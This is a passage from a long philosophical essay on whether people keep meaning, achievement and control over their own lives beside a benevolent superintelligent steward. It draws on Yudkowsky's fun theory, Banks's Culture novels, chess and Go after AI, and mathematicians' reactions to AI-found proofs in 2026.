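Yudkowsky thinks help can do damage just by being available. In his essay "Harmful Options" he imagines a computer game with a difficult route to the goal and an always-visible corridor that bypasses all the enemies and gives the same rewards. The corridor would make the game less enjoyable even for a player who never used it. *31 Laws of Fun* says more generally that a way around a challenge makes it "feel less real, even if the cheat is diligently refused". If he is right, the steward spoils Nerys's climb even if it never sends its helicopter.

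Alexander's review replies that people can already hire a helicopter to take them up a mountain, but climbers still climb because everybody knows that flying is cheating. Nerys has a better example nearby in Yr Wyddfa, or Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, which has had a railway to the top since the 1890s. Crowds of people still walk up it every year within sight of the trains, and few of them seem to think that the railway makes their walk unreal.

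The reply works better for shortcuts that a person turns down once, before starting to climb. A train is no use to someone stuck on a rock face, but the steward could lift Nerys off at any moment, including her most frightened, so she would have to keep refusing all day. Yudkowsky's corridor also runs alongside the whole game, so his claim is more plausible about rescue than about transport.

Everest offers some indirect evidence. As climbers got more help from ropes and forecasts, more of them came. Huey and colleagues' sample includes 1,916 first-time climbers from the sixteen seasons up to 2005 and 3,408 from the twelve seasons after that. So making the climb easier didn't put people off in general. But the newcomers were less likely to have climbed in Nepal before, and climbers who felt that the ropes spoiled the mountain may have gone elsewhere. Yudkowsky may be describing only one kind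 of person.

Even where he is right, he is describing how a climb feels, and Hurka's account of achievement doesn't depend on that. So a defender of the steward can admit that some residents would enjoy their climbs less but still deny that the climbs would be less valuable.

### Danger left in place on request

David Udell, who wrote about *Deep Utopia* online, makes an objection that doesn't depend on feelings. Some people want to be the first to discover an important theorem, or to help someone who would otherwise have gone unhelped. Machines could leave some mathematics unexplored or some evil unresolved for them. Udell thinks this defeats the purpose, because helping someone isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask for the danger to stay, and finding a theorem isn't a pioneering discovery if an AI had to take care not to spoil it.

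He is clearly right about benevolence, for the same reason that the machines should stay on Mair's ward on Thursdays. *31 Laws of Fun* similarly warns novelists that a better world will have few victims to rescue, and advises them to give its people something less awful to care about than an invading Dark Lord.

Discovery is a less clear case. As Bostrom told Bi in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), people with very long lives might not want to learn all the answers at once. Ignorance could become scarce, and they might save some for a special occasion, like a rare champagne. A mathematician who saved a theorem this way could still enjoy working it out, and would understand it as well as any pioneer. But if she wanted to give the world knowledge it lacked, she should have asked the steward for the proof years earlier. Saving a puzzle does little harm when it has no practical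 use, but it would be monstrous to hold back the cure for a disease.

Udell's argument therefore applies to people who want to do good that would otherwise go undone, but not to Nerys, who climbs for its own sake and never thought the danger helped anyone. Udell concedes that people could find plenty of meaning after AI if they are content to matter within their own part of the culture. Those who want to matter to the world as a whole would mostly have to go without.

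A danger is the same kind of thing whether or not someone has chosen it, and choosing it doesn't make it trivial. A fall onto rock does just as much harm either way. If Ifan were stranded on a ledge, Nerys would choose to climb up to him, at the same 1% risk and on the same holds as on Saturday. The rescue differs from her Saturday climb because she would have a reason to reach the ledge even if getting there were perfectly safe. Danger adds to what is at stake, but it can't give her a worthwhile goal if she didn't have one already.

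These dangers would still differ from today's, because the steward could remove them and people today often can't. Alexander wonders whether a utopia might have its own Amish, who farm knowing they will go hungry if the corn fails, or whether people might enter a simulation and live as Napoleon with no memory of having chosen to. The simulated Napoleon's dangers would feel unchosen, but he would be wrong about them, much like someone in Nozick's tank. The farmers would know they had chosen theirs, but if the corn failed, their children would go hungry without having chosen the risk, and a benevolent steward would have to decide whether to feed them.

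## Steering one's own life under a stronger helper

If the steward feeds the farmers' children whenever the corn fails, their dinner no longer depends on how well their parents farm, and hardly anyone would object. But if the steward also made everything Nerys tried succeed, so that every concert went well and every quarrel with Ifan ended happily, she would have a pleasant life but almost no part in directing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about this problem in his essays on fun theory in late 2008 and early 2009.

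### What fun theory asks of a good future

Yudkowsky thought most imagined utopias were places nobody would want to live. In *31 Laws of Fun* he advises novelists and futurists to picture an ordinary day for someone who has been in the utopia for a while. A tired peasant would be overjoyed to hear he never had to work again, but might be less pleased two months later.

Yudkowsky uses "fun" to mean something closer to a good life than to enjoyment. The philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people in the same brain state could have different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said they could, if one loved a real person and the other loved a puppet without feelings. Ord thought "fun theory" was an odd name for this view.

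In the essay "High Challenge", Yudkowsky calls for better work instead of no work. He imagines one programmer making a computer game harder while another writes software to get players past the hard parts. If this continued long enough, players would end up staring at a screen that read "YOU WIN". He would rather clear away drudgery to make room for tasks that challenge people. He makes an exception for goals whose result matters far more than the effort. For example, he thinks someone who had spent twenty years looking for a cancer cure should buy one if passing aliens offered it for thirty dollars.

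The steward instead takes the tasks with large effects and leaves the rest, regardless of how interesting they are. Nerys therefore lost one of the most absorbing problems she ever had, holding back a river on a small town's budget, but kept the washing-up. By Yudkowsky's standard this is nearly the reverse of how the work should be divided, although her climbing partly compensates.

In *Emotional Involvement*, from January 2009, Yudkowsky adds that what people do should have lasting consequences. Some video games had moved him to tears, but none had affected him as strongly as helping one real person. Events in a game have little effect once the player puts it away, so a series of great games doesn't make a life story. He finds a similar flaw in any life where someone forces all choices to have equal consequences or grants every wish at once.

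Some of his readers replied that players keep the skills and friends they acquire. This is even more true of a choir. A bad performance in March might make the altos rehearse hard for their June concert, and they might still tease the woman who came in a bar early. Life in the reserved domains can have lasting consequences, provided the steward doesn't fix every mistake.

Yudkowsky also wanted people to have abilities of their own. In *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), he points out that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people today depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepts that civilization needs specialists for now, but suggests that a society with power to spare could let people spend their lives acquiring new strengths. Readers objected that hunter-gatherers also divided their work, and that people who had to make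 all their own tools would have less time to learn what interested them.

The objection is fair, since buying a rope that somebody else made doesn't make Nerys less free. But Yudkowsky's idea has a more plausible version. In *Free to Optimize*, he describes living by one's own strength as shaping one's own future, imperfectly, with some grasp of how actions lead to consequences. Nerys can do that with a bought rope, as long as she knows how much weight it will hold.

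### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky defines a helper as something that steers a person's future in roughly the direction that person already wants. Human helpers do this loosely. Even devoted parents can't foresee most of what their child will do, so the child still has plenty to decide. A far more intelligent helper might leave the person much less to decide.

A stronger helper worries Yudkowsky for two reasons. Strong help can break the link between what people choose and what happens to them. People who believe help will always come may also stop trying, as some heirs do with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. The helper could keep them trying by pretending it wouldn't step in, but Yudkowsky rejects this because he wants to steer his life, not just believe he does.

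He illustrates the broken link with an example. An AI predicts that a woman, left alone, will earn $999,750. It wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250 and leaves, and she goes on to earn $999,750. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money herself. But if she had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have predicted that and given her $1,000,000.

Another AI has a policy of giving her a flat $1,000,000 and leaving her to earn what she can, so she ends up with $1,999,750. It has given her four thousand times as much as the first AI did, yet one side in Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue holds that it has interfered with her life less. The reason is easier to see if we write the two policies as rules:

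top-up: outcome = max(earnings, target)

gift: outcome = earnings + gift

Under the top-up, extra effort doesn't raise her total income while her earnings are below the target, whereas under the gift every dollar she earns adds a dollar to it. A safety floor uses the same formula as the top-up but with a much lower target, here $20,000.

| She earns | Top-up to $1,000,000 | Gift of $1,000,000 | Floor of $20,000 |
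|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 | $20,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,200,000 |

She gains nothing by moving from $10,000 to $15,000 under either the top-up or the floor. But the floor affects only people who would otherwise be very poor, while the top-up cancels the efforts of nearly everyone. One of Yudkowsky's readers preferred an unconditional income, which is a small gift to everyone. It protects people from poverty as a floor does, but even the poorest keep whatever they earn on top. It costs more than a floor, but the steward could afford it.

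Most of what Nerys cares about isn't money, but the same rules apply. If the steward secretly arranged for people to fill the chapel whenever ticket sales were poor, it would be topping up her audience. If it gave every choir a warm hall and a decent piano, it would be making a gift, and a choir could still sing to empty seats. Mountain rescue is a floor because it prevents the worst outcome but doesn't get anyone to the summit.

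### Whether the AI's reasoning matters

In the dialogue, a defender of the $250 replies that the AI pays in advance and then leaves. If the woman stopped working the next day, she would have only the $250, so her fortune depends on her effort.

The critic answers with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about a very accurate predictor. A player may take only a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box. Otherwise the closed box is empty. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million. The critic applies the same reasoning to the AI's gift and concludes that if she had decided to be idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given her more.

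Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's Problem, and many would take both boxes. But if the AI made its payment every year, the flaw would be clear without the puzzle. A woman who did nothing this year would get a larger payment next year, because the AI would expect little from her.

The defender then tries a harder case, in which the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 because it wants her to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The critic objects to this too, although the payment and the result are the same as before. The defender finds that rather frightening, because it seems an AI could help such a person only if it reasoned in the right way. The critic replies that it doesn't matter who cures cancer, or how, but someone who wants to make a fortune by her own efforts already cares how she gets the money. An AI that respects her wishes has to respect that one too.

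One reader's simpler answer is that she cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less hard. If she had earned only $899,750, an AI aiming to bring her total to exactly $1,999,750 would have given her $1,100,000, while an AI making a flat gift would still have given her $1,000,000. The two AIs follow different rules that produce the same payment in one case. She can object to one of the rules while caring about an AI's private thoughts only because they determine which rule it follows.

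Parents do something similar. When Ifan was six, Nerys played draughts with him and made deliberate mistakes whenever he was losing. One afternoon he played so well that she didn't have to. He won by his own moves, but she would have made sure he won anyway. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for an action even if someone was waiting to make sure they did it. By that reasoning Ifan deserves credit for his moves, though he had no control over whether he won. Likewise, a resident could take pride in her work even if the steward was always ready to make up for any shortfall, but she couldn't say she was steering.

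### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky took his solution from the law. He had long thought that courts followed precedent out of respect for the past, which reminded him of the reverence for medieval rabbis at his Orthodox Jewish school. Then he learned that precedent also makes courts predictable, so people can sign contracts and make plans knowing how the law will treat them. On this view, a judge's job is to provide steady conditions in which people can improve their own lives, and judges needn't try to make the world perfect. A reader pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made much the same case long before.

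A superintelligence could help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand and use, and then staying out of individual lives. Yudkowsky compares such rules to gravity. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so they learn how it works and design their aeroplanes accordingly instead of praying to it.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence that sets up these rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He wouldn't program this vision into an AI, because he thinks an AI should get its values from what humanity would want on reflection rather than from its programmers.

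The steward is always present, but it could still govern by rules like these. In Nerys's valley, it could publish a map with a line on it, keep the river on one side of the line, and let people build what they liked on the other. Nerys would then know the risk of putting her shed by the water.

Fixed rules can be harsh. One reader gave the example of a good man who carelessly drives into somebody loathsome and has to pay, though a court free to follow its sympathies might let him off. Another complained that a system that puts predictability ahead of correcting its mistakes shouldn't be called a justice system. A kind steward could correct the many such cases it saw, but each exception would make its rules less predictable. A third reader was almost certain that he would prefer fixed unemployment benefits to an official who decided whether the money would make him lazy. He seems right about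 benefits, and a fixed minimum of support would also soften most of the harshness that worried the others.

Good rules may also be hard to make simple. "Nobody dies by accident" is short, but applying it takes much judgement about risks and what counts as an accident. Yudkowsky replied that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can still predict their decisions because people can reason similarly. He admits that modern law fails his own test, since nobody can know all the regulations, and suggests a constitutional rule that a person must be able to read the entire law in a month.

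### When the rule-maker foresees the results

An AI that could predict someone's income to the dollar could presumably also predict how its rules would affect people. Suppose the steward had been in charge when Nerys was young, and had foreseen that she would stay in the valley under one set of rules and move to Cardiff under another. If it adopted the rules that kept her in the valley, it would seem to have chosen her life, even if it then kept those rules stable and never interfered with her again.

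Whether the steward has steered Nerys's life depends on what it would have done if she had been different. If it chose the rules to keep her in the valley, it would have chosen other rules for a more restless Nerys, and she would have stayed too. Her wishes would then have made no difference to whether she stayed. If it chose the rules because they prevented the most drownings, and merely foresaw that she would stay, it would have chosen the same rules for a more restless Nerys, and she would have left. The steward can foresee her whole life without steering it, as long as it doesn't choose the rules to bring about what it foresees for her.

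Even a steward that wanted to steer everyone would find it hard to do with general rules. Suppose it can choose among 1,024 workable sets of rules, each of which must apply to everybody. Because 1,024 is 2^10, that choice gives it full control over at most ten independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether Nerys leaves the valley and whether Mair becomes a nurse. Each further fact doubles the number of sets it needs, so to control one such fact in each of a million lives, it would need 2^1,000,000 sets. It could get that many by writing very long rules full of special cases, so residents have a reason to want short, uniform rules even if they could memorize long ones.

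The residents would still have to trust the steward not to change the rules. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's plans for AI that wanting an AI to follow a fair process for combining everyone's wishes was still one person's wish, and that many people would regard imposing it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. But Washington left office after two terms, so the comparison suits an AI that vanishes when its work is finished better than it suits the steward, which can still redraw the line on the map. In Philip Pettit's terms, that power is domination even if the steward never uses it, though it wouldn't stop Nerys from steering while the rules held.

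### People who want different rules

Yudkowsky's stable rules are the same for everyone, but people differ in what they enjoy and in how much help they want. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, goes through his laws one by one and objects to many of them on these grounds. Under one law, improvements in people's lives should come as pleasant surprises, and her whole response is a written scream. She dislikes suspense so much that she once left the room during a television show to look up what would happen, because her best friend wouldn't tell her.

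She also has little desire to live by her own strength. She would like to play the flute now, without waiting until her seventeenth century of life, when she is scheduled to whittle one. She plans to make butter someday but is glad she doesn't have to make it whenever she wants scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of a difficulty but chose to let her struggle, she would resent it as she resented pointless exercises at school.

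Alicorn adds that when people in a designed world can't have something they want, they will know that somebody decided they shouldn't have it. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's comparison with gravity, because nobody chose the strength of gravity and nobody can be asked to reduce it. But if the river swept away Nerys's shed, she would know who had drawn the line, and the whole valley would soon be asking the steward to move it, which is close to the praying Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

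Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, answered that Yudkowsky never meant an AI to enforce these laws. He thought they were meant to help readers notice what is wrong with imagined utopias. That fits Yudkowsky's refusal to program his own picture into an AI. But a steward would still have to choose some rules, and Alicorn's complaint would apply to those.

Another reader, Will Sawin, proposed adapting the rules to individuals without letting individuals choose them. Someone who only wanted to play the flute would start life with one and earn everything else by playing it. This would suit Alicorn better than whittling, but the steward would have a separate set of rules for each person, and so the power to arrange each person's life. Letting towns adopt different rules and letting people move between them would be safer. Alicorn could then live in a town that published its plans for the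 next century, while people who liked surprises lived elsewhere.

### Full control over a small area

If the steward sticks to gifts, low floors and a few stable rules within the reserved domains, Nerys's choices there count in full. This would still not have satisfied one of Yudkowsky's readers, who wanted "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme that an AI had devised.

If Nerys wants to steer her own life, it matters little that the reserved domains are a small part of the world, as long as they contain most of what shapes her life. They contain a good deal of it. Marrying Ifan's father, having Ifan and staying in the valley all did more to determine how she lives than anything the council ever voted on. Yudkowsky feared that people would feel diminished beside far greater minds even if those minds left them alone, but Nerys could feel that way and still be steering her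 own life.

Some decisions have little effect on the world when one person makes them but a large effect when millions do. One family can move to an empty stretch of coast without affecting anybody else, but a million families would transform it. The same is true of how many children people have. If a steward made every decision of this kind, Nerys could still choose her curtains, but not which county to live in. To let her steer her own life, the steward would have to set general limits, such as a maximum number of houses on each stretch of coast, and let people decide for themselves within them.

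Nerys might also give up control inside the reserved domains by asking for too much advice. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes tools that give people more options and leave the judgement to them from tools that make the decision. It warns that when a system handles a task from start to finish, human participation may become nominal. Suppose Nerys is wondering whether Ifan should change schools. The steward could tell her what each school is like, including things she would never have found out, or it could tell her which one to choose. She could ignore its choice, but if she had followed its advice fifty times and never regretted it, she would need a very good reason to ignore it the next time. Even if it were sensible to ask each time, asking every morning could make her much like one of Amodei's "puppets".

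A person can ask for advice and keep control. A ship's captain who takes on a local pilot still decides which port to sail to, and Nerys could decide what she wanted for Ifan before asking how to get it. The steward could help by announcing that it would answer questions of fact and warn her of serious harm, but otherwise not say which option it preferred. This would rule out the worst mistakes and leave the ordinary ones to her. Ifan might then suffer for her freedom to choose, by spending an unhappy year at a school that the steward could have told her was wrong for him.

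## Living beside superior minds

Even if the steward never tells Nerys which school to pick, she knows that it could, and that its choice would probably be better than hers. It also knows more medicine than Mair and could write better hymns than anybody in the valley. Some writers think that people lose something just by living beside a mind like that.

The worry is about being both outclassed and unneeded, but a person can be one without the other. A country doctor's patients still need her even if her sister, who practises abroad, is far more gifted. The best thatcher in a town of slate roofs is not outclassed, but nobody there needs a thatcher.

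### The Culture and the extra lion

Yudkowsky takes up this worry in *Amputation of Destiny*, using Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is probably the best-known utopia in science fiction. Some thirty trillion people live in it, mostly on enormous ring-shaped habitats. They stay healthy for three or four centuries, don't use money and don't have to work. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the habitats and the starships. The ships don't need their human crews, whose status Banks describes in *A few notes on The Culture* as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

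Yudkowsky thinks the Minds are the Culture's main problem. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who also takes over the role of main character. Four children help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army before they arrive and then beats her himself. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, because the children could have led the army themselves.

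Yudkowsky doesn't think greater minds diminish people just by existing. He believes the universe is so large that it already contains minds far beyond his own, and this doesn't bother him. He asks whether people who already had the Culture's health and wealth would want such minds created in their own neighbourhood. He imagines an opponent objecting that nobody could have the wealth without the Minds, and answers that in that case the Minds are a necessary evil.

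Yudkowsky writes that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". Banks had written something similar in his first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas*, where the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. Its Contact section therefore goes out to improve less fortunate civilizations. Yudkowsky doesn't accept this as a solution, because the Minds could do the good works better and faster, so the humans are only playing parts that somebody gave them to supply meaning. He adds that rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue.

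### Banks's defence

Banks agreed that people hate to feel useless. In his essay on the Culture, he wrote that one of the most important tasks of a stable civilization is to balance people's freedom against their need to feel that they contribute. The Culture's factories could run themselves, but people who enjoy supervising them can do as much of it as they want. Most citizens share in Contact's good works only vicariously. In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers. He thought this was still better than nothing, and pointed out that the Culture, unlike the lady's husband, hadn't helped to make anyone poor.

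Banks told Roberts that creativity matters a great deal in the Culture, but only at what we would call an amateur level. People make things because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do better. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled a scene from *Look to Windward* in which Ziller, a famous composer, asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but denies that this diminishes his achievement. As the reader remembered it, the Mind compared his work to climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter.

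This is a good reply to the complaint about being outclassed, for the reasons that make Nerys's climbing worthwhile. It is a weaker reply to people who feel unneeded. A citizen's pride in Contact may be harmless, but it is rather like the pride of a football supporter who says "we won" when the team would have won without him.

Banks could have made more of how people can need one another. The Minds don't need Nerys, but Ifan and the other altos do. If people only need somebody to need them, their children and friends can meet that need without any help from the Minds. But the Culture doesn't depend on its human members, and Yudkowsky also seems to want a civilization that does. He says that people need a destiny to make for themselves.

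One of his readers thought that people might stay useful even to Minds, through what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a widget, the Mind can make one fewer widget and two more gadgets. Another reader answered that the matter and energy that sustain a person could go into a second Mind instead, which would produce at least a thousand times as much. So Minds might find some use for the people they already have, but would have no economic reason to want more.

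### Keeping the Minds off the field

Yudkowsky suggests keeping superintelligences off the playing field where people live. The steward does this on a small scale by staying out of the eisteddfod, so the choir never has to compete against it. But Yudkowsky would presumably still object, because the steward takes over decisions through which people would shape their own destiny. Losing those decisions is a largely political loss, and singing in a choir can't make up for it.

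He also suggests giving human-level minds different emotions so that they wouldn't feel overshadowed. He is thinking partly of people who don't exist yet, but changing Nerys's emotions would look a lot like giving Taylor's Sisyphus the substance that made him long to roll stones. If she has lost something, the treatment would only hide the loss from her, though it would be more like curing a fear of spiders if she feels bad without having lost anything.

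Finally, people could grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace was good for them. A reader, Zubon, objected that out of six billion people, somebody would want to grow as fast as possible, and the first to become a Mind would make everyone else's efforts superfluous. Yudkowsky replied that a governing AI could separate people who grew too fast from the rest, or make time run more slowly for them. Another reader expected this to divide society, since people living at different speeds would struggle to deal with one another.

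People's growth would also create a problem for the steward. If Nerys came to understand rivers and treaties as well as the steward does, she would have as good a claim to manage them. The steward would eventually have to explain why it was still in charge, unless it forbade people to grow, which would make it look less benevolent.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers saw no problem to solve. One, luzr, welcomed Minds for the sake of diversity and had never expected to be the main character. Another remarked that when a tap breaks, people call a plumber and don't worry about their self-reliance. Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was stating his own wishes, which most people probably didn't share, without arguing for them. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could argue about things people want for their own sake, except by describing cases that bring out those wants. That may be a fair answer about his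 own wishes, but the claim that humans need to be needed is about people in general, and people in a few fields have already had to live with machines that surpass them.

### Chess with the machines in the stands

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997. A phone can now beat any human player. Chess.com reached one million members in 2010, 100 million in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, according to its *Chess Stats* page. By early 2026 it had 250 million. Many of those accounts must be dormant, but *State of Chess* (2026) reports that members played more than 23 million games on 17 February 2026, excluding games against computers. The open database of Lichess, a free rival, contains over seven billion rated games.

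Since 1997, tens of millions of people have taken up chess, a game in which they will never come close to the best player, and most of them presumably knew that when they started. These figures don't show that Deep Blue helped chess, because Chess.com opened ten years after the match and much of its growth reflects smartphones, the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy. They also don't show how many people gave up the game in 1997.

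Audiences don't insist on the best chess either. Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com Empire Makes More than USD100m a Year* gives YouTube followings of 2.3 million for Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players alive, and 5 million for Levy Rozman, a much weaker player with a gift for explaining. In November 2026 Euronews covered a world title match between two young grandmasters in Geneva. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology* (2026) reported that the official broadcast offered viewers an AI move predictor and running estimates of each player's chances. With these, a spectator who barely knew the rules could spot a grandmaster's mistake before the grandmaster did.

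The players weren't allowed to see any of this. Professional chess depends on keeping machines away from the board, which is Yudkowsky's first remedy, and organizers work hard to catch cheats. The remedy has worked in chess. The champion is now only the best human player, but young people still devote their lives to winning the title.

### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol, a South Korean and one of the greatest Go players of his generation, wanted to be the best outright. In 2016 he lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. He retired in 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with his country's professional Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been the only reason he retired. But he later told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game.

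Most Go professionals kept playing. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have played. The professionals' decisions improved significantly once such programs existed. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

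The event that ended Lee's career therefore also gave players who wanted to understand Go the best teacher in its history. The study measured the quality of moves, not how players felt about them, so some of those who improved may have shared his disappointment. Go was never in much danger as an activity, but whether it survived as a calling depended on what a player had wanted from it.

### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

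Some mathematicians have always thought of their work as a kind of game. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) recounts that Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose his career when he learned that he could earn his living "by playing". *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* argues that chess is still a poor guide to what will happen in mathematics, because winning a chess game doesn't help anyone understand the orbits of the planets. Science depends on mathematical results, so a machine that finds them better and faster than people is useful in a way that a chess computer isn't. The essay predicts a world full of marvellous devices that no human understands.

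In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The solution drew on work by human mathematicians. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how his nine-year-old son taunted Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, that evening because a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. The problem was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems.

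Aaronson guessed that she was feeling every emotion at once. She had lost a central ambition, but she could feel vindicated, because many colleagues had doubted the conjecture. Everyone else in her field was also now in the same position. Her own text messages that night were mostly about the proof. She found it so badly written that she needed an AI to help her read it, and she called its main construction "alien craziness". She still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She could also imagine a heavenly future for mathematicians with creative ideas, which AI would help them check and carry out.

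Henry Yuen had mixed feelings too when an AI solved a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's earlier results hadn't affected him in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the coming proof and hurried to publish a milestone of their own before it appeared.

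The mathematicians were right to hurry if they cared about being first. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman compares mathematicians to the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott, and writes that "a territory, once seen, can't be seen first again". First discoveries run out, and this separates mathematics from chess more deeply than its usefulness does. Every game of chess offers a new chance to win, however many games machines have won, so machines don't use up anything that players want.

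In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), written in September, Aaronson didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to. If he proved one, it would be for enjoyment or edification, which would make his profession a game by default. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture within hours of each other. The next day Aaronson published *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), in which he reported doing so even though he hardly likes alcohol. In an earlier talk, *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, he had said that most people already find meaning in things like family, community and music, and that the minority who wanted to be needed for discoveries should perhaps "just get over ourselves". He may well have been right, though his reaction in November suggests he found this hard to do.

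Some of the distress was about jobs. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, warned an audience of about 150 students and staff that the profession the students were entering might not exist when they graduated. The audience interrupted him angrily on every slide. The steward guarantees everyone an income, so the fear of losing jobs would mostly disappear under it, but Lederman's fear would not.

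### Whether understanding is enough

Other mathematicians deny that being first was ever the goal of their work. *End of Civilization News* quotes Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He compares mathematical ideas to children, and does not want AI to help him with his ideas, just as he does not want it to educate his children. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and says that what machines now produce was always a residue of mathematical work rather than its product.

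The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem about prime numbers, tested this view. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, which a proof-checking program has verified and no human has read through. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move against Lee Sedol that no human expert would have expected. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and conclude that mathematics isn't under threat.

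Their definition doesn't change the fact that the machine settled whether the hypothesis is true. But they are right that there is still a great deal to understand. McBurnett also reports Terence Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less credit for solving a problem first and more for digesting proofs. Tao thinks the most valuable part of digestion is finding the right proof of a result, which may be quite different from the first one. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) says that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles.

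Understanding a proof, like loving someone, is hard to replace because nobody can do it on another person's behalf. Explaining proofs to other people is easier to replace. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis may soon explain the proof better than any professor could, and mathematicians would then be students. *The Dark Night of Mathematics* raises the worry that even studying would lose some of its value. It describes the experience of learning a theorem as a conversation with whoever discovered it, perhaps centuries ago, and a machine's proof has no such person behind it.

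It is too early to know how many mathematicians will settle for understanding. Most of these reactions came within weeks of the news, and Aaronson may not feel in ten years as he did in November. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October were already working out how to carry on, according to Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026). Mathematics seems likely to survive as an activity because many people enjoy it. It can also survive as a calling for people like Scholze, though probably not for someone who needs to find what nobody has found before.

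Life under the steward would therefore be easier for Nerys than for Moshkovitz. Choirs and climbing are much more like chess than mathematics, because nobody outside them was waiting for the result.

### When everyone knows who will win

Chess is also relevant to Alexander's doubt that weightlifting would stay interesting once a computer could predict every lift. He explains on Astral Codex Ten that nobody could then hope to discover a hidden talent or a better way to train.

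A chess computer knows the best move without knowing which human will win. Still, forecasts of results have existed for decades. Chess ratings predict a player's average score, counting a draw as half a point, from the gap between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 200 points above her opponent can expect to score 76%, and one rated 400 points above can expect 91%. Spectators can look up these figures before a game and still come to watch, perhaps because upsets are more fun when people know how unlikely they were.

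Certainty of losing would be worse. If the choir learned in January that it would lose the August eisteddfod whatever it did, the altos could still try to sing well, but they could hardly try to win. Their neighbours would have little reason to sit through the adjudication.

Alexander's example may make the danger look more general than it is, because a weightlifter who hears a forecast can lift less than the computer predicted, but not more. A chess player who is told she will open with her king's pawn can move another pawn instead. It is therefore hard to keep a forecast accurate in any game that depends on choices once the players know it, unless the computer can find a prediction that stays true after everyone has heard it.

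## Losing a part in politics and history

Nerys's old council still argues about the date of the fair, which no forecast can settle. But that is a small decision for people who once looked after a river. Many philosophers have called politics the highest human activity. Astral Codex Ten remarks that Bostrom barely touches on it in *Deep Utopia*, although even a world without poverty would have open questions, such as whether the law should allow climbing zones without rescue. The steward's residents can still discuss such questions, but they no longer decide them.

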